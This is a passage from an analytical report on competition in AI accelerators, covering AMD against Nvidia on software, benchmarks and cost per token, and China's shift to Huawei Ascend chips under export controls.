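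Much of this capacity may arrive late or never. A contract may depend on financing, and a data centre needs land, a power connection and cooling before it can use any chips. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, says the company could ship significantly more chips than it forecast but wonders whether customers would install them on time (Millward 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). Nvidia's orders face the same delays. Air Street Press was tracking about 2 million of Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell GPUs in mid-2026, and fewer than 5% of them were running.

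## AMD: a second supplier that cannot run CUDA programs directly

Few companies can design their own accelerator, so most buyers who want an alternative to Nvidia need another supplier. AMD is the obvious candidate because any company can buy or rent its Instinct GPUs, and it has decades of experience as the second supplier of PC processors. Thanks to the licence it gained through IBM's second-source rule, AMD's PC processors ran programs written for Intel's unchanged, so buyers could compare the two companies' chips on price and speed alone. AMD lacks that advantage in AI. Its GPUs have a different instruction set from Nvidia's, so a compiled CUDA program doesn't run on them until someone translates or rewrites it.

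### Translating CUDA programs

AMD's counterpart to CUDA is ROCm, a mostly open-source collection of drivers, compilers and libraries first released in 2016. Programmers write ROCm kernels in HIP, a version of C++ that AMD deliberately made almost identical to CUDA's. For example, a CUDA program reserves memory with cudaMalloc, and a HIP program uses hipMalloc. AMD supplies tools that read CUDA source code and make these substitutions. They also replace calls to Nvidia's libraries with calls to AMD's, and AMD's compiler then produces instructions for its own chips. PyTorch's developers maintain one set of CUDA code and convert it this way automatically when they build the AMD version.

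CUDA programs translated for AMD's chips often run slowly. Nvidia's GPUs execute threads in groups of 32, whereas AMD's data centre chips up to the MI355X use groups of 64. A kernel written for groups of 32 may leave half of each AMD group idle or give wrong answers. The translation tools also can't convert code written in PTX, Nvidia's low-level language, which experts use mainly in the kernels where speed matters most.

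Some CUDA functions have gone a long time without a HIP equivalent. In January 2025 Nvidia added a function that copies many pieces of data in one batch. According to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), AMD's version arrived only with ROCm 7.14 in 2026. Until then, vLLM had to copy the pieces one at a time when it moved a model's stored context between an AMD GPU and ordinary memory. This was so inefficient that none of AMD's best results on one large model, MiniMax M3, kept stored context in ordinary memory. Nvidia's best results did so whenever the chips were serving more than about 20 sessions at once.

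Independent developers have tried to run unmodified CUDA programs on AMD's chips. Andrzej Janik began ZLUDA, which translates compiled programs, while he worked at Intel. AMD paid him to adapt it from 2022 until early 2024, then lost interest, and he published the code. He withdrew it that August after AMD's lawyers said the company's permission to publish was not binding, then restarted from an older version with a new sponsor. In July 2024, the British company Spectral Compute released SCALE, which compiles CUDA source code directly for AMD's chips. It therefore avoids translating the output of Nvidia's compiler, a practice that Nvidia's licence forbids.

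Neither tool has done for AMD what Rosetta did for the Mac. Large AI companies have their own source code and do most of their work in PyTorch or vLLM, which already support AMD. They gain little from running an old program unchanged if it leaves much of an expensive chip's capacity unused.

### The training tests of 2024

SemiAnalysis spent five months in 2024 comparing AMD's MI300X with Nvidia's H100 and H200 for training. The MI300X was rated about a third faster than the H100, at 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second compared with 989 trillion. In tests multiplying large matrices, the H100 reached about 720 trillion, or 73% of its rated speed, and the MI300X reached about 620 trillion, or 47%.

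The testers also trained several language models, including versions of Llama and Mistral. Nvidia's standard software worked without special help. AMD's public release of PyTorch had so many faults that AMD's engineers had to supply a custom version, which took hours to build. Without those engineers' help, a buyer would have had a much slower chip, or one that didn't work.

SemiAnalysis thought AMD had no chance of closing the gap at that point. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, quickly arranged a call with the firm, and AMD has since adopted many of its suggestions, including more automated testing. In June 2025 AMD entered MLPerf Training, the industry's standard speed benchmark, for the first time. It submitted results for one test, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, and reported that its MI325X finished up to 8% sooner than Nvidia's H200. Nvidia had already moved on to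 its Blackwell chips and submitted results for every test, including one that trained a model almost six times as large.

By July 2026, Shan and colleagues gave AMD a great chance of success if it could fix the production of its new racks and its shortage of stable machines for developing and testing software. vLLM's maintainers reject any proposed change that fails a set of mandatory tests, which prevents new code from breaking vLLM on chips where it already worked. AMD wanted its GPUs to have at least 90% as much coverage in these tests as Nvidia's by that month. Its engineers were making progress until managers moved some of their machines to other uses.

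### What a token costs

A buyer who has got a model working on both companies' chips can compare them by cost per token:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of chip, power and hosting / millions of tokens produced per hour.

SemiAnalysis publishes such comparisons in InferenceX, an open benchmark called InferenceMAX until February 2026. AMD and Nvidia both contribute improvements to the software it uses. Its AgentX test replays recorded sessions of a coding agent, starting with 393 from SemiAnalysis's own staff. An agent sends the model a long, growing history at every step, so chips can reuse stored results for most tokens, which makes the average token very cheap.

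In November 2026, SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* compared chips running GLM 5.3, a Chinese model with 744 billion parameters, with each user receiving 100 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis estimates that a hyperscaler pays $1.50 an hour to own and run AMD's MI355X and $1.73 for Nvidia's B200. A million tokens cost $0.028 on the MI355X and $0.029 on the B200. Dividing the hourly costs by these figures gives about 54 million tokens an hour for the MI355X and 60 million for the B200. Tokens were slightly cheaper on the MI355X because the B200 produced 11% more of them an hour but cost 15% more to own and run.

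The gap was much wider on other models. The table combines those November figures with figures from SemiAnalysis' September comparison, *Agentic Inference Costs*. The B300 is a version of the B200 with more memory, and the GB300 is the equivalent chip in an NVL72 rack.

| Model | Tokens per second for each user | AMD MI355X | Nvidia B200 or B300 | Nvidia GB300 rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 (November) | 100 | $0.028 | $0.029 | no figure |
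| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (November) | 100 | $0.003 | $0.001 | $0.001 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (September) | 50 | $0.018 | $0.008 | $0.011 |
| Kimi K3 (September) | 50 | $0.063 | $0.103 | $0.038 |

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, too many for one server with eight B200s, so operators have to split it across several. Quilici and colleagues reported in August that, until shortly before, vLLM could not use speculative decoding with one common way of splitting a model, which made the B200 very slow. The MI355X has 50% more memory than the B200, but that can't explain its whole advantage, because the B300 has as much memory as the MI355X and cost about the same as the B200. Nvidia's GB300 rack was cheaper than all three.

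Which chip is cheaper also depends on how fast the answers must be. A chip that serves many users at once reads the model's parameters from memory once for all of them, which lowers the cost of each token but slows each answer, so an operator who wants faster answers has to serve fewer users at a time. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar*, a million tokens cost $0.039 on Nvidia's GB200 rack and $0.132 on AMD's MI355X at the slowest of three speeds. At the fastest, they cost $0.334 on the GB200 and $0.258 on the MI355X. On several other models, the MI355X couldn't compete at high speeds. In August, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* showed that Nvidia's B200 could reach 200 tokens a second on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 with prompts of about 8,000 tokens, but the MI355X could not.

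Number formats can also reverse a ranking, because chips run faster with compact ones. In the September comparison, the MI355X ran agent sessions on Qwen3.5 for 66% less than the B200, but it used a 4-bit format while the B200 used an 8-bit one. By November the B200 also used a 4-bit format, and its cost had fallen from about $0.018 to $0.007, at twice the speed. Better software probably explains part of that improvement.

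AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* makes a similar complaint about a comparison in which Nvidia used a 4-bit format and had the model guess three tokens ahead. With 8-bit numbers and no guessing on either side, AMD's chip was cheaper than the GB300 at speeds above 60 tokens a second per user. The 8-bit comparison is useful for a buyer who needs that accuracy. But most buyers have no reason to turn off guessing, which makes their tokens cheaper, so Nvidia's lead in supporting it is a real advantage.

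Rankings also change within weeks. The changes that SemiAnalysis listed in November imply that GLM 5.3 cost about $0.062 on Nvidia's B200 and $0.026 on AMD's MI355X at the start of October. AMD's chip was less than half as expensive, but about six weeks of software improvements for Nvidia's chip removed almost all of that advantage. In August, Quilici and colleagues found that the MI355X matched the B200 on one measure of DeepSeek V4 Pro's cost until the 21st, when Nvidia and the start-up Inferact improved vLLM.

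Many of AMD's best results come from ATOM, its own program for serving models. Quilici and colleagues found that almost no AI laboratory uses ATOM in production because it is missing too many features. A laboratory that serves its models with vLLM or SGLang will often get less performance from the chip than AMD's best figures suggest.

Poor software can cost a buyer more than any discount on the chips would save. In August, AMD's chips cost up to five times as much per token as Nvidia's when running GLM 5.3 at 150 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* concluded that Nvidia would still have been cheaper at that speed if AMD had given its chips away, because the buyer would have had to power and host so many of them. With a fivefold gap, free chips would make AMD cheaper only if hardware made up more than 80% of its hourly cost.

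### What AMD paid for its largest orders

AMD's October 2025 agreement to supply OpenAI with 6 gigawatts of GPUs included a warrant that lets OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. OpenAI gains the right to buy them in stages, as it takes delivery of the GPUs and as AMD's share price rises. It can buy the last of them only if it purchases the full 6 gigawatts and the share price reaches $600, up from about $165 just before the announcement. Meta agreed to a similar deal in February 2026, also for 6 gigawatts and up to 160 million shares.

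At an AMD share price of $600, OpenAI's warrant would be worth $96 billion. Shan and colleagues calculate that this is about 105% of what OpenAI pays for the racks, so OpenAI would recover the full price and make a small profit. These figures imply that the hardware costs about $91 billion, or $15 billion per gigawatt.

AMD did not expect to give up that much when it signed. At $165 a share, the same 160 million shares would have been worth $26 billion, or 29% of the hardware's price. AMD's share price rose by 24% on the day of the announcement. With about 1.6 billion shares outstanding, that added more than $60 billion to the company's value, roughly twice what OpenAI's shares would have been worth at the new price. Investors evidently thought the order was worth more than the shares AMD had promised in return. About 30% is therefore a better guess than 105% for the discount AMD had to offer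 its first major buyer, although the value of a warrant with so many conditions is uncertain.

PC makers of the 1980s got a second source by refusing to use a chip without one. AMD, by contrast, had to pay to become OpenAI's second source, partly because OpenAI would have to help make the software work and partly because an order from a leading laboratory reassures later customers. Anthropic placed an order in July 2026, although Shan and colleagues list Anthropic among the buyers with discounts tied to AMD's shares. Microsoft is also returning to AMD, having skipped the two chips after the MI300X because of that chip's unreliable memory and poor software.

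Meta's order may do less to displace Nvidia than its size suggests. Most of the order is for a version of AMD's new MI455X with half the computing silicon and half the memory stacks. Meta's engineers chose this version for the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. According to Shan and colleagues, the Meta laboratory that builds its leading AI models has no interest in it and would much prefer Nvidia's Rubin.

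### Helios

AMD's Helios rack, which competes with Nvidia's racks, links 72 MI455X GPUs at full speed. MI355X GPUs could link at full speed only in groups of eight, which was one of their main disadvantages on large models with many experts.

In November 2025, Su said OpenAI's first gigawatt would start going into service in the second half of 2026, according to Constellation Research's *AMD's data center, PC units shine in Q3*. AMD launched Helios in July 2026 and shipped the MI455X in volume in the third quarter. Kovar reported that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle all had their first racks running by early November. AMD therefore started on schedule, and Su told investors that production was growing as planned.

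Shan and colleagues were less positive about how fast AMD could build the racks. Helios uses loose cables inside each tray of chips, a design that had caused Nvidia trouble with its Blackwell racks. Nvidia removed the cables from Vera Rubin, but too late for AMD to copy the change. The MI455X's signals also weaken too much as they cross the rack. In Meta's version, about 85% of the links need an extra chip to restore the signal, and a rack can need more than 550 of these chips. They add cost and use power, and technicians have to tune them when setting up a rack.

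The first shipments do not show whether AMD can solve these problems at scale. AMD expects customers to install about 3 gigawatts of its systems in 2027. Nvidia's Vera Rubin had already brought in $20 billion by the end of October.

AMD estimates in *AAI 2026* (2026) that Helios will produce up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Vera Rubin, based on one model, its own performance estimates and projected hourly prices. This estimate warrants caution because the MI355X's ranking in InferenceX's results varied so much between models, and because AMD needs new kernels for the MI455X.

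### AMD's revenue and Nvidia's prices

AMD's data centre revenue was $8.546 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y* (Blackwood, 2026). That figure combines accelerators with server processors, where AMD has been taking share from Intel for years. AMD doesn't publish the split, but it expects AI revenue to overtake server processor revenue only in the fourth quarter, according to the Chinese report *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (东方财富网, 2026). Accelerators must therefore have brought in less than half the total, or under $4.3 billion. Nvidia's data centre revenue in about the same period was $107.6 billion, at least 25 times AMD's accelerator revenue, although Nvidia's figure includes networking and some processors.

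AMD forecasts total revenue of about $17 billion for the fourth quarter. If its other businesses stayed level, the data centre business would bring in about $12 billion, including more than $6 billion from accelerators. AMD expects total revenue to grow more than 80% in 2027, while Nvidia has forecast growth of 75% for its whole business. If Nvidia's data centre revenue grew at that rate, AMD's accelerator revenue would be only about 6% of the combined total even if it tripled from $4 billion a quarter to $12 billion.

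AMD has probably not restrained Nvidia's list prices much so far. Nvidia's gross margin was still about 75% in the October quarter, compared with 54% for AMD as a whole, and Nvidia is passing higher memory costs on to its customers. Rental prices also suggest that AMD has had little effect. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA B200* (2026), produced in partnership with AMD, reports that cloud companies charged an average of $4.71 an hour for an MI355X and $7.80 for a B200. The MI355X's typical output was about 30% higher than the B200's on two of the three models tested and 14% lower on the third. At those prices a B200 rents for 66% more than an MI355X, although SemiAnalysis estimates that it costs its owner only 15% more. Customers are apparently paying extra for Nvidia's software and a lower risk of trouble.

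AMD's limited supply also weakens its effect on prices. AMD told investors that demand exceeded what it could make, and it depends on TSMC and the same few memory companies as Nvidia. A customer who can't get an AMD chip for another year can't credibly threaten to switch this quarter. The largest buyers may still use AMD's offers to win private concessions from Nvidia that would not appear in list prices.

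AMD has had a clearer influence on the design of Nvidia's chips. The MI455X has 12 stacks of fast memory, compared with eight on Rubin, and would have read data much faster than Rubin as first planned. Shan and colleagues report that Nvidia responded by asking memory makers for stacks that run about 40% faster than those AMD uses. This raised Rubin's memory speed to 22 terabytes a second, just below the MI455X's 23.3, but memory makers struggled to meet the target and Rubin's production was delayed. Nvidia accepted the delay to keep its chip from falling far behind AMD's, even though it had little need to compete on price at the time.

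## China: what happened when Nvidia's customers had to switch

Companies in the United States can compare AMD's chips with Nvidia's and stay with Nvidia if switching would save too little. Chinese companies have had less and less choice since 2022, because the US government has restricted what Nvidia may sell them and their own government has restricted what they may buy. China is therefore the nearest thing to an experiment in forced switching, though an imperfect one, because the chips that replaced Nvidia's were also much weaker and in short supply.

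### How Nvidia lost its Chinese sales

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia it needed licences to export its best accelerators, the A100 and H100, to China. Nvidia responded with versions that had slower connections between chips. In October 2023 the US restricted those too, and Nvidia designed the H20, which had about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but kept fast memory and connections.

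On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 as well. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, but it could not ship another $2.5 billion and took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and parts it had committed to buy (Nvidia, 2025). According to The Decoder, Nvidia said its adjusted gross margin for the quarter was 61% and would have been 71.3% without the restrictions.

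That summer the Chinese government became the larger obstacle. The US started issuing H20 licences in July 2025 and planned to take 15% of the proceeds, but Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia sold no H20s to China in the quarter to July. In August Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, and in September the internet regulator reportedly told the largest companies to stop buying another chip Nvidia made for China. Fortune also reported that officials were asking whether Nvidia discriminated against Chinese customers by obeying US export rules. In November Reuters reported that Beijing had ordered state-funded data centres to use domestic AI chips.

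President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200 if the US government received 25% of the revenue. By May 2026 the US had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had not formally approved the imports (MLex, *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay*, 2026). Nvidia's November 2026 outlook still includes no data centre computing revenue from China (Wraight, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*, 2026).

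Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put the company's share of the Chinese market at 95% before the controls, about 50% in May 2025 and zero that October. Its revenue from Chinese companies fell less sharply.

| Fiscal year ending | Revenue from companies based in China | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| January 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% |
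| January 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% |

Nvidia assigns this revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters. It previously used the shipping destination and changed its method during the last of these years, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Chinese revenue therefore includes chips that a Chinese company buys for a data centre in Malaysia. It also includes gaming cards. H20 sales to China were very small after April 2025, so most of the $19.7 billion probably came from sales like these.

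### Ascend, CANN and the other Chinese chips

Huawei, best known for telecoms equipment and phones, became the main supplier of replacements with its Ascend chips. At first these were only partly Chinese. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, that found processor silicon from TSMC and memory from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled large amounts of both.

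Huawei's main chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, relies more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors into the same area as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for Rubin. Huawei also made the chip's two pieces of processor silicon about 40% smaller than the 910C's, probably because large pieces too often came out defective. As a result, the 950 has about half the rated computing power of an H100, compared with about three quarters for the older 910C. The 950 recovers some of the difference by supporting more compact number formats.

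Huawei is even shorter of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor, so it makes two versions of the 950. The 950PR, for processing prompts, probably uses slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. The 950DT, for generating answers, gets the HBM because that stage depends more on memory speed.

Huawei first released CANN, its counterpart to CUDA, in 2018, and it is still far less mature. A separate Epoch AI analysis describes the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable". Developers also can't copy the structure of a CUDA kernel. On the 910C, for example, one type of core multiplies matrices and another does the remaining arithmetic, and the two exchange data through shared memory. An attention kernel alternates between the two kinds of work, so engineers have to plan it differently from a kernel for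 an Nvidia GPU.

In August 2025 Huawei said it would open CANN's source code, which would let outside developers fix faults themselves. Epoch AI thinks this could start the same cycle that improved CUDA, in which leading laboratories push the hardware hard, find its weaknesses and help the supplier fix them. Chinese laboratories are very short of computing power, so they have a strong reason to take part.

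Cambricon, a specialist in AI chips, also gained from Nvidia's absence. Its shares rose 15.7% on one day in August 2025, making it China's most expensive stock, according to Fortune. Alibaba, Baidu and the start-up Biren make accelerators too. But each company has its own software, so Chinese developers who leave CUDA have no single platform to switch to. These companies also all compete with Huawei for Chinese HBM.

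### Many weak chips in place of a few strong ones

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. Copper cables connect the chips within a rack and optical links join the racks, so every chip can reach every other at full speed. According to SemiAnalysis, each 910C has a third of the performance of a Blackwell chip, but a CloudMatrix has five times as many chips as Nvidia's NVL72 rack.

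| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Peak 16-bit operations a second | 300 quadrillion | about 180 quadrillion |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| Operations a second per kW | 0.54 quadrillion | 1.24 quadrillion |

By Tom's Hardware's power figures, a CloudMatrix would need about 335 kilowatts to match one NVL72, 190 more than Nvidia's rack uses. At an assumed price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, that extra power costs about $100,000 a year, which is small beside the roughly $3 million price of an NVL72. The larger difficulty is getting the power at all, and China is well placed to do that. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how China's rapid expansion of electricity generation could help it narrow the gap in AI.

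Huawei planned to ship the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a system of 8,192 Ascend 950 chips, by the end of 2026. Huawei can't connect that many chips to each other at full speed, so it puts 64 in a rack, joins 16 racks into a pod of 1,024 chips, and then joins eight pods. Data for a distant chip has to pass through shared links that may be congested. This design suits a model with many experts if the software keeps most of the traffic between nearby chips. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to tell how well the system works in general.

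### DeepSeek's move to Ascend

DeepSeek trained the models that made it famous on Nvidia's H800, one of the slowed-down chips for China. According to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100*, DeepSeek's researchers got 60% of an H100's inference performance from Huawei's Ascend 910C and expected hand-tuned kernels to improve on that.

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but Epoch AI reports that they could not complete a single training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips. This fits the pattern that training is harder to move to other chips than inference is.

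DeepSeek had much more success with inference. In October 2026 it released DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its models. TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) shows that DeepSeek had not abandoned Nvidia. On 1 December it added the code it uses on Huawei's Ascend chips. By then, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), Ascend 950 chips were handling a large volume of live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model.

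*DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (叶, 2026) reports DeepSeek's results. With prompts averaging about 98,000 tokens, the typical user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received 138 tokens a second. Each card generated revenue of 118 yuan, or roughly $17, an hour at off-peak prices. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000, so a card that stayed this busy would generate revenue equal to its price in seven weeks, before the cost of servers, power and staff.

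These figures show that Ascend can support a fast commercial service, but they overstate the chip's performance. DeepSeek reused stored results for 97.2% of the input, so the chips had to process only about 2,700 of the 98,000 tokens in an average prompt, according to *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* in the Chinese newspaper 科技日报 (Science and Technology Daily, 2026). DeepSeek also rewrote its arithmetic, memory access and communication code specifically for Ascend, and had the processor prepare each batch of work while the accelerators were still working on the previous one. It has not published comparable figures for its Nvidia chips, so outsiders can't tell which are cheaper to run.

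Other companies can now start from DeepSeek's code instead of repeating the work. In *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, Chu (2026) acknowledges that adapting software to Ascend had previously meant "high barriers and slow returns". Outsiders still have to write some important parts, including the system that stores results across many machines and the one that divides requests among them.

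*Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026) reports that DeepSeek is also planning a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips, and will develop programming tools with Huawei. Each chip is equivalent to half an H100, so the site would provide about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei would make 320,000 950DTs in 2026, so the site would take half a year's supply.

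### What moved and what stayed

Chinese companies have mainly moved inference to domestic chips. In an interview with Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese government-linked institute, predicted that companies would run more of their services on domestic chips and keep their best foreign ones for developing new models.

Chinese companies have done some training on domestic chips. In 2025 Huawei trained its own 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips. Like Google with its TPUs, it controlled both the chip and the software. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible. Epoch AI finds that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia chips when they can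 get them.

Chinese companies have still been able to get a lot of Nvidia computing power, by using smuggled chips and renting others in data centres abroad. ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign capacity they can reach through the cloud at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power of all the Ascend chips Huawei would make that year. In November 2026, according to Parekh, the US government moved against both smuggling and foreign rentals. Until then, many Chinese companies had kept using Nvidia's chips by moving their work abroad.

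### How far supply falls short

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to count its cooling units, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated which chips Huawei had available to fill them. Their estimate is that it was running about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, though the range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's estimated capacity, and far more than even the top of that range.

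Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the chips and other computing equipment at the Horinger site use 170 megawatts. That is about 48,000 H100-equivalents per 100 megawatts, compared with 121,000 for Nvidia's GB200. The next building, due in early 2028, would add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 megawatts, which is less computing per watt than Horinger has now. China has enough electricity to tolerate this inefficiency, but that does not increase its supply of chips.

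Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei would produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million accelerators. Because Nvidia's chips are much faster, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s, about 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Only about 240,000 of the Ascends would use Chinese HBM. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the US restricted them in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

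Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, so the memory shortage should ease. The gap between the chips themselves will then matter more. Somala and Bye (2026) note in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei has brought its next chips forward, but they still think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030 because export controls limit both its manufacturing and its memory.

### How strong the lock-in turned out to be

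DeepSeek's Ascend service shows that a capable company can leave CUDA for inference when it has to. A company that can still buy Nvidia's chips compares the cost of porting its software with what it would save by buying a rival's chips. A Chinese company that doesn't port often has to make do with less computing power, so porting is worth almost any cost. The Chinese government also helped Huawei by giving it customers who could not wait for better software.

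However, DeepSeek did not release its production code until 20 months after the H20 restriction, and more than four years after the first export controls. The failed training run delayed DeepSeek but not its American competitors. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, and listed immature domestic chip software among the causes, along with export controls and tighter limits on learning from American models' output.

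Much of the delay came from the hardware, so its full length overstates CUDA's hold on customers. A laboratory would prefer a B300 to an Ascend 950 even if their software were equally good, because the B300 has almost seven times the peak speed. The H20 is a better test of CUDA's hold, because Chinese companies bought $4.6 billion of H20s in a few months even though the 910C had about five times the rated arithmetic speed. Some of that demand reflected Nvidia's software, but the H20 also read memory faster than the 910C, and Huawei could not make enough chips to replace it.

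Beijing's refusal to approve the H200 is further evidence of lock-in. The government probably expected many Chinese companies to go back to Nvidia, because it would have had little reason to keep Nvidia's chips out if those companies already preferred Ascend.

China's experience supports different conclusions for inference and training. For inference, dependence on Nvidia's software delayed DeepSeek's move to another chip but did not prevent it, even though that chip was much weaker. A large American buyer should find the move easier because it has better alternatives, such as TPUs. For training, most Chinese laboratories went to considerable trouble to keep using Nvidia's chips, though it is unclear how many would have done so if a Chinese chip had been as fast and as plentiful.

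### Whether export controls protect Nvidia's platform

Huang has argued that the controls damage the US technology industry. He says Chinese developers were going to build AI anyway, and that by cutting them off the US pushed them to write software for Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. In August 2025 he said China could be a $50 billion opportunity that year if Nvidia could offer competitive products, according to Fortune. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also links the restrictions to faster progress in Chinese chips and warns that the centre of AI development could shift to China. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, agreed in 2026 to be bought by Nvidia.

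The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wants to keep the export controls. It calculates that if the US exported 3 million H200s in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Epoch AI's figures make this plausible, because an H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100 and the shipment would equal more than three times Huawei's 2026 output. The council also says that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. Epoch AI's estimates imply a much smaller gap but support the same general conclusion.

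The two sides disagree partly because the council is concerned with how much computing power China has, and Huang with which platform its developers learn. Both can be right, because the controls can hold back Chinese AI for years and still give Huawei the users it needs to improve CANN.

Losing the Chinese market has cost Nvidia surprisingly little so far. Its revenue doubled in a year with almost no Chinese data centre sales, because buyers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could make. The loss would matter more if supply caught up with demand. By then, to sell in China again, Nvidia would have to win back developers who had spent several years on Ascend, and Beijing would still have to allow the sales.

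### Ascend outside China

A Huawei official said in September 2026 that the company wanted its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, to run every AI model in China and beyond, according to Koh. Its most promising foreign customers are companies that want to run open Chinese models cheaply. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 $40,000, Nvidia's chip provides 3.4 times as much peak arithmetic per dollar but the same memory speed per dollar. Ascend could therefore be competitive at generating answers, particularly now that DeepSeek has published code for it.

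Foreign buyers of Huawei's Ascend chips would have to accept higher power use, less mature software and some legal risk. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using the chips could break US export rules. The same month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a system based on Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement within a day.

Supply is a more basic limit. Huawei can't yet meet demand at home, and every chip it exports is one fewer for Chinese laboratories. It may still send small numbers abroad to win early customers, because the Chinese government has political reasons to support such sales. But until Chinese factories produce far more HBM, Ascend is unlikely to take enough foreign business to affect Nvidia's prices.

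## How Nvidia defends its position: supply, acquisitions and money for customers

A shortage of fast memory keeps Huawei from exporting many chips. Nvidia's other rivals can buy that memory, but they compete for it with Nvidia, which has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars. Nvidia also releases a new generation of chips about every year, buys technology it lacks, and helps its customers pay for its products.

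### Reserving supply

Every leading accelerator needs a processor made in an advanced factory, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging, which mounts the processor and memory side by side on a densely wired base. TSMC does most of this packaging, and three companies make nearly all the memory. Nvidia reserves capacity with all of them, often years ahead.

Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the October 2026 quarter, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the results Nvidia filed with the US securities regulator. Boardroom Alpha's copy of Nvidia's financial commentary gives the figure for a year earlier.

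| Quarter ending | Supply commitments | Quarterly revenue | Commitments as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | $57.0 billion | 0.9 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $96.2 billion | 2.9 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $115.8 billion | 3.4 |

Nvidia's results and forecasts imply revenue of about $425 billion in the year to January 2027 and $745 billion in the year after. At the 72–73% gross margin it expects, the goods it sells in that second year would cost it about $205 billion. The commitments would cover nearly two years of purchases at that rate.

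In a shortage, these reservations limit what rivals can sell. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that Nvidia would take about 60% of the world's capacity for TSMC's main type of advanced packaging in 2026. That would leave about 40% for everyone else, including Google, Amazon, AMD and OpenAI, even if most buyers preferred their chips. Unlike Intel's rebates, which made it harder for AMD to win customers, Nvidia's reservations make it harder for rivals to supply customers they have already won.

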